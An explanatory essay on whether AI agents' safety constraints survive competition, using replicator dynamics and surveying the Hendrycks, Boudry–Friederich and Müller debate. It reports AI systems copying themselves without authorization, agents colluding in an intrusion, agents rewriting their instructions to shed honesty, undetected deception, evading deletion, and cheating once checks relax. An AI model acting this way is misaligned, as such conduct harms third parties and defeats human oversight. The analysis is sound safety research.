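# Do Safety Constraints Survive Competition Between AI Agents?

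## What competes, what a safety constraint is, and what does the selecting

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as writing code, answering customers or negotiating a price. Many agents can do the same job, and the people who run them keep some, copy some and drop the rest. A population here is all the agents that could replace one another in this way, such as the purchasing agents that rival software firms offer to the same retailers. Evolutionary game theory, developed in the 1970s to study contests between animals, describes how the make-up of such a population changes. It matters for AI safety because some agents accept limits that their competitors do not, and in 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would work against the agents that accept them.

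A *safety constraint* is a limit on an agent's behavior that it keeps even when breaking it would help it win. For example, a purchasing agent has a safety constraint if it never lies about rival offers, however much money lying would save. If it treats lying as a drawback to weigh against the saving, it has only a preference, which a large enough saving will outweigh. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves this for a simple agent that adds up the value of its task and the value of good conduct with fixed weights. As the stakes of the task rise, the probability that the agent puts the task first approaches one, even in situations where people never reward it for doing so.

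The *cost* of a constraint is the payoff that an agent gives up by keeping it, compared with an otherwise identical agent without it. The agents must be otherwise identical because, if a scrupulous agent with a weak model loses to an unscrupulous one with a strong model, the difference in models may explain the whole loss. The cost is zero as long as the agent has no temptation to break the constraint, and negative if customers pay extra for it.

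*Fitness* is the rate at which people or programs keep, copy or adopt one type of agent relative to the others. Han (2023) explains in *Evolutionary game theory* that evolutionary game theorists usually treat payoff as fitness. This is a large simplification for AI, because an agent can earn a lot for an owner who never lets anyone else have it.

### Selection, adaptation and choice

Suppose that after a year fewer purchasing agents refuse to lie. Customers may have kept hiring whichever agents got the lowest prices, which pushed out the honest ones. This is *selection*, a change in the population without a change in any single agent. Brennan and colleagues give everyday examples, such as a customer giving the next job to the agent that completed the last one, or a platform cutting off an agent for breaking a rule.

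Or the agents themselves may have changed, which is called *adaptation*. For example, an agent might lose a deal after answering honestly, then rewrite its own instructions to be vaguer next time. Training that rewards low prices can also adapt the model inside the agent.

A constraint can also disappear because people decide to drop it. For example, the managers of a software firm might drop their two-week honesty test after hearing that a competitor has dropped its own. This is *deliberate choice*, in which people consider the constraint itself and foresee what they will lose by keeping it. Customers choose too, but they may choose on price alone and never learn that the constraint exists. Their choices then select against honesty even though nobody wanted dishonest agents.

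Evidence for one process does not carry over to another. An experiment in which a single agent learns to lie does not show that liars would crowd out honest agents, and a company that abandons a safety test has not lost a contest for survival by doing so. The literature does not always separate adaptation from selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step during training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems, but also likens it to the growth of a single organism. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training only as development, with selection acting on whole trained models and their descendants. The narrower usage is more helpful here, so training counts as adaptation, and selection starts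 when somebody picks which trained model to keep.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) says selection requires three things: individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. It doesn't mention genes, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would also work and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

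At least three things can carry a constraint from one generation of AI to the next. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The second is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of a user's request. The third is the developer's design, which consists of its training recipe, tests and safeguards.

| Carrier | Variation | Heredity | Differential copying |
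|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different data, training runs and fine-tuning | Exact in a copied file; looser when a new model trains on an old one's outputs | More running instances, more successor models |
| System prompt | Edits by people or by agents | Word for word, until the next edit | More agents running on the same text |
| Developer's design | Different decisions at different firms | Staff, publications, imitation | More products and firms that follow it |

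AI designers can alter heredity more easily than the other conditions. A constraint that exists only in a system prompt disappears when the next operator writes a new prompt, even if it served the previous operator well. More generally, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that design, not biology, determines how faithfully an AI lineage passes on its behaviour. They count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which takes three months to a year, though a generation of system prompts could be as short as an afternoon.

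Rivalry between agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for selection. Lewontin's conditions for selection do not include scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, and two types of agent in a booming market can both multiply while one shrinks as a share of the total. Conversely, Hammond and colleagues note that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible.

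*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Firms that decide which models to release are breeders. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the paper exaggerates how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in host computers, but grants that evolution did not produce this ability. It adds that breeding can fail too, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. That point holds whether or not Boudry is right, and it applies to safety constraints because a breeder who selects for sales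 and never tests for honesty exerts no pressure in favour of honesty.

### The replicator equation, with numbers

Given the payoffs, the change in a population follows from a short rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives for cultural as well as biological evolution:

new share of a type = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness of the population)

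A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. For small changes, this rule becomes the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(W − W̄)/W̄, where x is the type's share, W is its fitness and W̄ is the population's average fitness. The process it describes is called replicator dynamics.

If a safety constraint reduces an agent's earnings from 100 to 95, and unconstrained agents start as 1% of the population, average earnings are 95.05. After one generation, the unconstrained share is 1% × 100 ÷ 95.05, or about 1.05%. The ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents starts at 99 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.95 every generation. Unconstrained agents are 1.7% of the population after 10 generations, 12% after 50, half after about 90, and 99% after about 180. A small disadvantage therefore has little effect at first but eventually eliminates nearly all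 constrained agents, provided that nothing else changes.

How quickly the unconstrained type spreads depends on base fitness and generation length. The encyclopedia's version of the rule includes base fitness, the part of an agent's success unrelated to the interaction under study. Adding 900 to both payoffs, for the agent's speed, price and brand, makes them 995 and 1,000. The constraint still lowers the payoff by 5, but the unconstrained type now needs about 917 generations to reach half the population, instead of 90. With Lo and Zhao's generations of three months to a year, even 90 generations would take between 22 and 90 years. If agents rewrote their prompts daily, 90 generations would take about three months.

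The starting share also matters. If unconstrained agents begin as one in ten thousand, the 90 generations become 180. If there are none, they can never spread, because selection only multiplies what already exists. Adaptation does not have this limit. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a population whose inherited behaviour is fixed with one whose members learn and pass on what they have learned. The fixed population can take arbitrarily long to adjust when the best-adapted type is initially rare, and inherited learning removes this dependence on the starting share. A population with no rule-breakers is therefore safe from selection for rule-breaking for now, but its members may still learn to break rules.

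Now suppose that an inspector has a 1% chance in each generation of catching an unconstrained agent, and fines it 500. The expected fine is 5, so the unconstrained agent earns 95 on average and loses its advantage. At a 2% chance it earns 90 and its type declines. Enforcement can therefore work even when detection is unlikely, as long as the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the cost of the constraint. But the penalty must lower the agent's fitness. If the agent's owner pays the fine out of general funds and keeps making copies at the same rate, each type's share of the population changes just as it would without the fine.

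The calculation also assumes that the inspector catches agents one at a time. If the operator instead withdraws every copy after discovering a single breach, the average payoff is a poor guide to whether the unconstrained type will spread. Brennan and colleagues show that when all copies of an agent act alike and face the same event, the first unfavourable event removes them all. With a 1% chance of total withdrawal per generation, the unconstrained type has only about a 40% chance of lasting the 90 generations it needs to reach half of the population.

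### When payoffs depend on the others

An agent's earnings usually depend on which other agents it meets, though so far they have not. Han describes evolutionary game theory as the study of this case, where a strategy's fitness varies with the composition of the population. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R; if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S, say 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Two trading agents that can each misreport the quality of their goods are in this position.

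Under replicator dynamics with random meetings, cooperators always earn less than the average, so their share falls towards zero. They can avoid this if they meet one another more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Four agents have 10 tokens each and may put them into a common pot, which the organizer doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes all their tokens, each agent ends with 20. If one agent contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, it ends with 25 and the others with 15 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Each contributed token produces two for the group but returns only half a token to the agent that gave it. Games of both kinds are *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

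A constraint can lower the payoff of the agents that keep it without creating a social dilemma among the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the average payoff falls from 3 to 1 as defectors take over, so the agents and their owners have their own reason to want a remedy. In the example with 95 and 100, the average payoff rises from 95 to 100 as the constraint disappears, and any harm falls on somebody outside the population.

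### Who benefits from a constraint

Some constraints, such as a rule against lying in negotiations, protect an agent's partners, the agents or people on the other side of a deal. Partners can reward honesty by returning to honest agents and avoiding liars, if they can tell which are which. Other constraints, such as a refusal to delete files without asking, protect the customer who chooses the agent. Here the reward is most direct, because the customer who benefits also decides whether to use the agent again, though customers reward only what they notice.

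The constraints that matter most to public safety often protect third parties. For example, an agent might refuse to break into a stranger's server or to help with a weapon. The stranger never learns of the refusal and has no say in which agents will be running next year. The refusal only hurts the customer who wanted the job done. People who benefit from a constraint can reward it only if they have some influence over which agents get copied.

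In their model of human and AI coevolution, Lo and Zhao put this into a formula. An agent that helps humans gives up a fraction *c* of its resources. Humans hand out rewards worth a fraction *B*, which a helpful agent receives with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The helpful agent's advantage is therefore (2*s* − 1)*B*. If humans target rewards better than chance (*s* > ½) and this advantage is at least *c*, selection favours agents that always help. If helping takes 5% of an agent's resources, the reward must be at least 6.25% when *s* = 0.9 and 25% when *s* = 0.6. At *s* = ½, helpful and unhelpful agents are rewarded equally often, and Lo and Zhao prove that selection then never favours giving up resources to help, however large the reward. This holds even if the help makes humans more numerous and better able to support AI, because every lineage draws on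 that support whether or not it contributed.

Accurate targeting requires checking what agents do, which takes effort. Lo and Zhao find that when people who do no checking benefit equally, selection favours them, so checking is itself a public goods game. Law can shift the burden by making customers liable for break-ins by their agents. An agent's refusal to break in, which otherwise protects only strangers, then protects the customer too, giving the customer a reason to pay for it.

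Cooperation between agents is not the same as safety for people. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects cooperate by keeping silent, and the prosecutor loses the case. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a type of failure separate from conflict and failed coordination. For example, selling agents that jointly keep their prices up are cooperating at the buyers' expense. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to work separately set up a shared message board, and hundreds of them later took part in an intrusion into another company's systems. An experiment in which cooperators outlast defectors is therefore evidence about safety only if the cooperation benefits the people at risk.

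## The argument that selection favours agents without constraints

The best-known case for expecting constraints to disappear comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition will weaken whatever designers do to prevent it. On constraints, his reasoning comes down to five steps:

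1. AI agents will differ in how strictly they are constrained.
2. People will keep, copy and imitate agents, so later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. A weaker constraint leaves an agent more options, so weakly constrained agents will do better and spread faster.
4. Competition between companies and between states is strong enough to outweigh what designers want.
5. The most influential agents will therefore be weakly constrained.

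Hendrycks imagines companies giving their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't lie" or "never break the law". Some less responsible companies loosen the second rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". They don't set out to build criminal agents, but an agent with a slightly looser rule brings in slightly more money, and companies with less successful agents copy its design.

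### Will agents differ, and will the differences last?

The first premise would fail if one developer supplied nearly every agent and gave them all the same constraints. Hendrycks considers whether a careful laboratory could bring this about by selling its system so cheaply that others have little reason to build their own. He finds this highly improbable because armies, companies and private individuals want different things from AI and will adapt it to their own purposes.

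Agents with different purposes may still share a constraint. A hospital and a law firm could run very different agents on a single model that refuses to forge documents for either of them. The premise therefore requires that users can loosen constraints as well as add skills. As an example, Hendrycks notes that within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to make it refuse.

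In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. Animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, so their lineages branch like a tree, but AI developers also borrow from competitors and sometimes design a system from scratch. For natural selection to apply, Hendrycks requires only that each version resemble the one before, whether through copied code, reused training data or imitation.

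The looser requirement seems to fit constraints better. Suppose that ten firms sell purchasing agents, and one finds that its agents earn more when it tells them only not to get caught. If the other nine copy that instruction into their system prompts, the constraint can disappear from the market within a week, even though no firm has failed and no model has been retired. Borrowing makes ancestry harder to trace, but it can also make a trait spread faster. Redesign is a bigger problem for the argument, because a developer who starts again can restore a constraint that had disappeared.

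### Why more options might mean more fitness

The third premise rests on a simple fact about choice. Let S be the set of lawful actions open to an agent, and U the set of unlawful ones. The best payoff available from both sets together is at least as high as the best payoff from S alone:

max(S ∪ U) ≥ max(S)

An agent that is free to break the law can always do what a law-abiding agent would do. It may rarely do anything else, as Hendrycks notes, but it does better than the law-abiding agent whenever breaking the law benefits it and nobody finds out.

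For example, suppose two purchasing agents each earn 100 per deal honestly, and in one deal out of 20 a lie about a rival offer would bring in another 40. An agent that never lies averages 100 per deal, and one that lies in those deals averages 102. If agents are copied in proportion to their payoffs, the lying type grows from 1% of the population to half in about 232 generations.

But an agent with more options also has more ways to make a mistake. Suppose each discovered lie brings a fine of 500. Lying is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 8%. An agent that estimates the chance at 5% will lie, and if the true chance is 12%, it loses an average of 20 per lie. Its earnings fall to 99 per deal, so the agent that never lies now does better. A strict rule protects an agent from misjudgements like this. That protection matters less as agents get better at predicting whether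 they will be caught, and Hendrycks is mainly concerned with agents much more capable than those of 2023.

The inequality also depends on other people treating the two agents alike. A supplier who knows that an agent might lie can refuse to deal with it, which is one reason having fewer options is an advantage in some games. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold when agents judge their chances well and their partners cannot tell which agents are constrained.

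Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to shutdown. A company is more likely to deactivate an AI system that is easy to switch off than one that is deeply embedded in its daily operations. Accepting shutdown is a safety constraint, and it puts an agent at an unusually direct disadvantage, because an agent that has been shut down does no more work and is not copied again. But a company may prefer to buy an agent it can easily remove, so the constraint could increase the number of agents sold while shortening the time each is used.

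### Does competition outweigh what designers want?

Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with examples from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It could master other games too, but people could no longer easily follow how it made its decisions. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step performance rose and human oversight fell, which Hendrycks takes as a sign that the desire for performance outweighs the economic incentives for safety.

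This history is weaker evidence about constraints than about transparency. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it needed no rule against lying or breaking the law. Developers gave up transparency because deep learning worked far better than the alternatives. That suggests they will give up a safety property when it greatly reduces performance, but a rule against lying may reduce it very little.

Boudry and Friederich challenge the premise in a different way. They start from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", a way of comparing evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and whether small changes in design bring small changes in success. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, while others barely qualify. For example,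 empires grow and shrink without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

For AI, Boudry and Friederich put most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the process. Designers direct variation when they propose changes whose effects they can partly foresee, and they direct selection when they decide which versions to release. Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more, because a designer who always picks the most docile version will end up with docile systems even if the changes are random.

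Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Dogs differ in aggression, puppies take after their parents, and owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to establish that natural selection will act on AI, then draws conclusions that are typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what to favour. The criticism is fair, because Lewontin's conditions do not determine which trait will win, just as the replicator equation does not until its payoffs are specified.

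Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He replies that people who select AI systems are under competitive pressure themselves, so they mostly select what keeps them competitive. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Elsewhere in the paper, he imagines wartime leaders who expect certain defeat unless they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons if they do. They may knowingly accept that risk. He adds in the appendix that a developer who breeds docile agents cannot stop others from breeding less docile ones, and that once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against it.

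Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear safety standards rose for decades, although early critics predicted that competition between providers would erode them, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it generates.

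A harsh market can favour an honest agent if the constraint costs little and enough customers can detect a breach. Suppose that honesty costs a purchasing agent 5% of its earnings, and that some customers check for lies and refuse to use agents that tell them. The dishonest agent loses its advantage once it has lost about 5% of its business, which is one customer in 20 if all customers are the same size. If honesty cost 40%, two customers in five would have to refuse.

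Airlines are an easy case, however, because the passengers who choose the airline are also the people who die in a crash. Nuclear power is the better comparison for constraints that protect third parties, since an accident can harm people who never bought electricity from the plant. Nuclear regulators could concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in many more ways, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They reply that developers and regulators will test such a widely used technology in many different ways, and that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes. Breeding did sometimes go wrong, as when some potato varieties became poisonous. They don't think any of this is a reason to expect selfish AI. But it is some reason to expect AI to lose constraints, because people can't select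 against failures they haven't thought of.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish AI would have an advantage as long as human criteria are "orthogonal or antithetical" to those of blind selection. This leaves a similar gap, because the two cases have different results for a constraint such as honesty. If customers dislike lying, the antithetical case, they will drive out liars. If they have no view on lying and only want low prices, their criterion is orthogonal to honesty, and any honest agent that charges more will lose.

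### Going feral, and the exchange in PNAS

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the result could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Even then, they think selection might not be blind, since an intelligent system could plan its own successors.

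In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder from ecosystem scenarios, terms that correspond closely to domesticated and feral. According to the technology site Stuff, they accept the central point of the domestication reply, that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe while people keep a breeder's control over it. They dispute how long such control can last.

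One reason is that AI developers breed for intelligence. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for size, which made neither harder to control. But the biologists' own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns in its statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that greater intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have bred chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control.

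The chess example shows that ability does not bring a motive with it. It is weaker evidence of what an agent could do if it had a motive or a badly worded instruction, because a chess program can only output moves. An agent whose job is to find flaws in software could use the same skill to escape the computer its owner keeps it on. Selection for that skill could therefore also increase the ability to escape. Biologists call a trait that changes because it is linked to a trait under selection a correlated trait.

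Müller and colleagues also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can download and modify a model whose developer has published its weights. In passages that Boudry quotes, they say that a developer may select for docility while platforms select for engagement, attackers for offensive ability and markets for speed of release. Boudry answers that this is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages. He thinks the variety of aims among those shaping AI makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He also thinks that if an attacker breeds a harmful agent, the harm comes from the attacker's intentions.

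His answer works better for selfishness than for constraints. Breeders with different aims may still want some of the same things, such as agents that are cheap and finish the job. If a constraint makes agents more expensive or less likely to finish, thousands of people can independently breed it out, even if none of them wants a less safe agent. But some buyers, perhaps banks and hospitals, will pay for strict agents. Many breeders would therefore probably produce a mixed population, with strict agents in some markets and loose ones in others.

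The two sides also disagree about current technology. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system for improving coding agents, keeps an archive of agents, has a language model write an altered version of one, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see such methods as gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry points out that success depends largely on two human-made tests, one on fixing software bugs and the other on programming exercises, so people still decide which agents reproduce. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Nobody set a standard of success in Tierra, and parasites evolved. The experiment ran in a sealed environment, but it shows that selfish replicators can arise in software.

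Boudry expects self-replicating AI agents to get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He also accepts a warning from Müller and colleagues that attempts to destroy such agents will favour those that are hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But an arms race can do a lot of damage without causing extinction, and agents that keep a constraint against evading deletion would be among the first destroyed.

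PNAS then printed a shorter version of his objections, and Müller and colleagues replied in July. Their most general argument is for precaution. They say that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also cause deaths. His examples include the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. Despite this disagreement, he and the biologists both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

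Boudry grants that the biologists are probably right about the limits of testing behaviour, but says that dog breeders were in the same position. The comparison leaves out how much harm one mistake can do. A breeder who misjudges a dog may get bitten, but a company that misjudges a model may already be running a million copies of it, all with the same flaw.

The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite demonstrate an ability that the ecosystem scenario requires. In one of them, the AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction to do so. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and make further copies, all without people choosing among them. They would have to survive long enough to do this, and somebody could find and delete an unauthorized copy the same day.

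Finally, they disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. He says that a moth that mimics another species leaves more offspring if the mimicry works, whereas a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

That last claim seems too strong for agents on sale. Hendrycks points out that people may adopt a product because it appears useful, whether or not it is. If a purchasing agent exaggerates its savings and its owner therefore buys ten more copies, the exaggeration has helped it spread, without any motive on the agent's part. Boudry is right that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people, but this lowers the fitness only of deception that somebody catches. An agent that exaggerates where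 nobody checks keeps its extra copies, which is the same advantage that "don't get caught" has over "never break the law".

A week after the July reply, PNAS published a proposal for settling how close AI is to evolving on its own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have regulators examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
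- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting or merging
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, sales or success at evasion
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots

One cited agent revised its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run, which suggests that some of these properties already occur together. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records, which list the prompts, memories, tools and merged models behind each version. Before release, they would also have to meet conditions such as ensuring that an agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, and that people could revoke every variant.

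These conditions are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh give no figure for how much variation or copying is too much. The lineage records could still help track constraints. If a refusal to lie is in version 12 of an agent's prompt but missing from version 13, a record would show when it disappeared and could show whether the versions without it had more descendants.

### Does the danger depend on selfishness?

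Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person unemployed is often selfish in this sense, even if it obeys every law and has no concept of a person.

Boudry and Friederich argue that such language explains little when people do the selecting. Breeders' taste for floppy ears already explains why cocker spaniels have them, so saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders adds little. Boudry makes the same complaint about the April paper's question of who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect.

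Even if this objection is right, constraints may still disappear. A purchasing agent that lies whenever it can get away with it may be loyal to its owner and have no interest in its own survival. It spreads because owners like the prices it gets. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction.

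Harm does not require much intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without a mind. The argument about constraints depends only on people copying agents for their results without finding out how the agents got them. Hendrycks himself argues that the AI systems that look most successful will be the most effective ones, including those that use illegal methods nobody detects.

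### Who controls copying, and what they reward

Both sides' favourite example is aviation. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI as governments regulate aviation, and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. He credits the regulator, while Boudry and Friederich emphasize both regulation and what passengers want. All three accept that a technology can become safer in a competitive industry if somebody with power over its success insists on safety, but they disagree about whether anybody will do this for AI.

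| Who decides what gets copied | What brings more copies | Likely fate of a costly constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or regulator who tests for the constraint | Passing the test | Spreads, if the test is accurate and passing is worth more than the cost |
| Customers who compare results | Low prices, finished work | Declines, though nobody wants it to |
| Attackers | Ability to do harm | Attackers remove it on purpose |
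| Nobody, because agents copy themselves | Copying fast and avoiding deletion | Declines if it slows copying or makes deletion easier |

Boudry and Müller and colleagues argue mainly about how close AI is to the last row. Hendrycks's fourth premise can hold well before then, in the second row, where people control all the copying. For example, a firm may own every copy of its purchasing agent and be able to delete them all in a minute. If it keeps whichever version closes the most deals and never reads the transcripts, it is still selecting for agents that lie.

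## Conditions under which a constraint is an advantage

Hendrycks's third premise, that agents with more options do better, assumes that other people treat constrained and unconstrained agents alike, which they often don't. A supplier may offer its lowest prices only to a buying agent that cannot leak them to a competitor. That agent has fewer options than one that can leak the prices, but it gets better offers.

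The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic for human bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the buyer would walk away. If the seller knows this and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the house sells for $16,000.

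The bet works only if the seller knows about it and cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. An AI agent's owner is in a similar position. If a system prompt forbids the agent to pay more than $16,000, the seller can ask the owner to edit the prompt. Human bargaining agents gain most from their instructions when the other side can see that they are hard to change, for example because the messenger has gone too far to receive new ones in time.

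The buyer's bet takes money from the seller, but a commitment can also benefit both sides. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. A rule against lying to partners likewise benefits both sides.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists later asked whether such commitments would survive selection. In 1992, Güth and Yaari proposed what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach, which Alger and Weibull (2018) review in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. In this approach, a player's preferences determine what it does, but its material payoff determines how fast its preferences spread. Players who care about keeping promises can therefore become more common if they gain more from other players' trust than they lose by keeping their promises. In Güth and Yaari's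 example, two players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with different preferences would earn less than the residents.

The survey illustrates the effect of visibility with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a population of payoff-maximisers, everyone defects and earns 1. Some newcomers then join who value mutual cooperation enough to cooperate with each other, but they defect against everyone else. If they are 1% of the population and meet others at random, they average 1.01. If they are half the population, they average 1.5, while the payoff-maximisers still earn 1.

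The newcomers need to recognise each other. *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya) shows that if selection acts only on the payoffs of the actions players choose, the population's behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing only its own action. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means everyone defects. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that a stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium if they cannot. An outcome is efficient here if no other strategy would give a higher payoff when everyone used it.

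A preference that other agents cannot detect changes only its owner's behaviour. Whenever it leads the owner away from the action with the highest payoff, the owner takes a loss that nobody else's response makes up for. An honest purchasing agent is in this position if suppliers cannot tell it from a dishonest one, and it meets them at random and never meets them again.

Visibility can also reward aggression. In another of the survey's examples, two players can each fight or yield. If both fight, each gets −1, and if both yield, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. A payoff-maximiser who faces a player visibly committed to fighting will yield, since 0 is better than −1. Fighters therefore spread until they are 10/13 (about 77%) of the population. An agent known never to compromise could do well for the same reason, so a visible commitment may be an advantage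 without making anyone safer.

### How reliably partners must recognise cheats

Most real agents are only partly visible to others. As Alger and Weibull report, Güth and Kliemt showed in 1998 that trustworthiness can be evolutionarily stable if others can observe it. A small example shows how reliable the observation has to be.

Suppose that an honest agent earns 3 from a deal and a cheat earns 5. Partners refuse to deal with any agent they recognise as a cheat, which leaves it with 1. If they recognise a cheat with probability *q* and never mistake an honest agent for one, a cheat earns on average:

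*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 − 4*q*

Cheats earn less than 3 when *q*, the share of cheats that partners recognise, is above one half. They earn 3.4 and spread at *q* = 0.4, but earn 2.6 and decline at *q* = 0.6. Partners must recognise a larger share when the payoff from cheating is higher. If it were 9 instead of 5, they would have to recognise more than three cheats in four, and if it were 21, more than nine in ten.

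Partners must recognise more cheats if they also refuse some honest agents by mistake. An honest agent refused with probability *f* earns 3 − 2*f*, which is more than a cheat earns only when *q* exceeds (1 + *f*)/2. If partners refuse one honest agent in five, they must recognise more than 60% of cheats. If they refuse honest agents as often as cheats, honest agents never earn more, however often partners refuse.

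Partners also need a reason to check. Suppose checking lowers a partner's payoff by 0.1 and catches 80% of cheats, and an undetected cheat lowers it by 4. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 3% of agents cheat. Below that level, partners will stop checking and cheating will become advantageous again. Honest agents may therefore never eliminate cheats, even in a market that favours honesty.

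Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes simulated repeated games in which some players check a partner closely until it has cooperated for a set number of rounds, and then check only occasionally. When checking takes a lot of effort, these players outcompete tit-for-tat players, which always copy their partner's last move. Han expects people to rely more on this kind of trust with AI agents, because the agents are less transparent than people and so take more effort to check. But fewer checks would also lower *q*, so an agent could behave well until its partners relax and then cheat.

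### When partners cannot refuse

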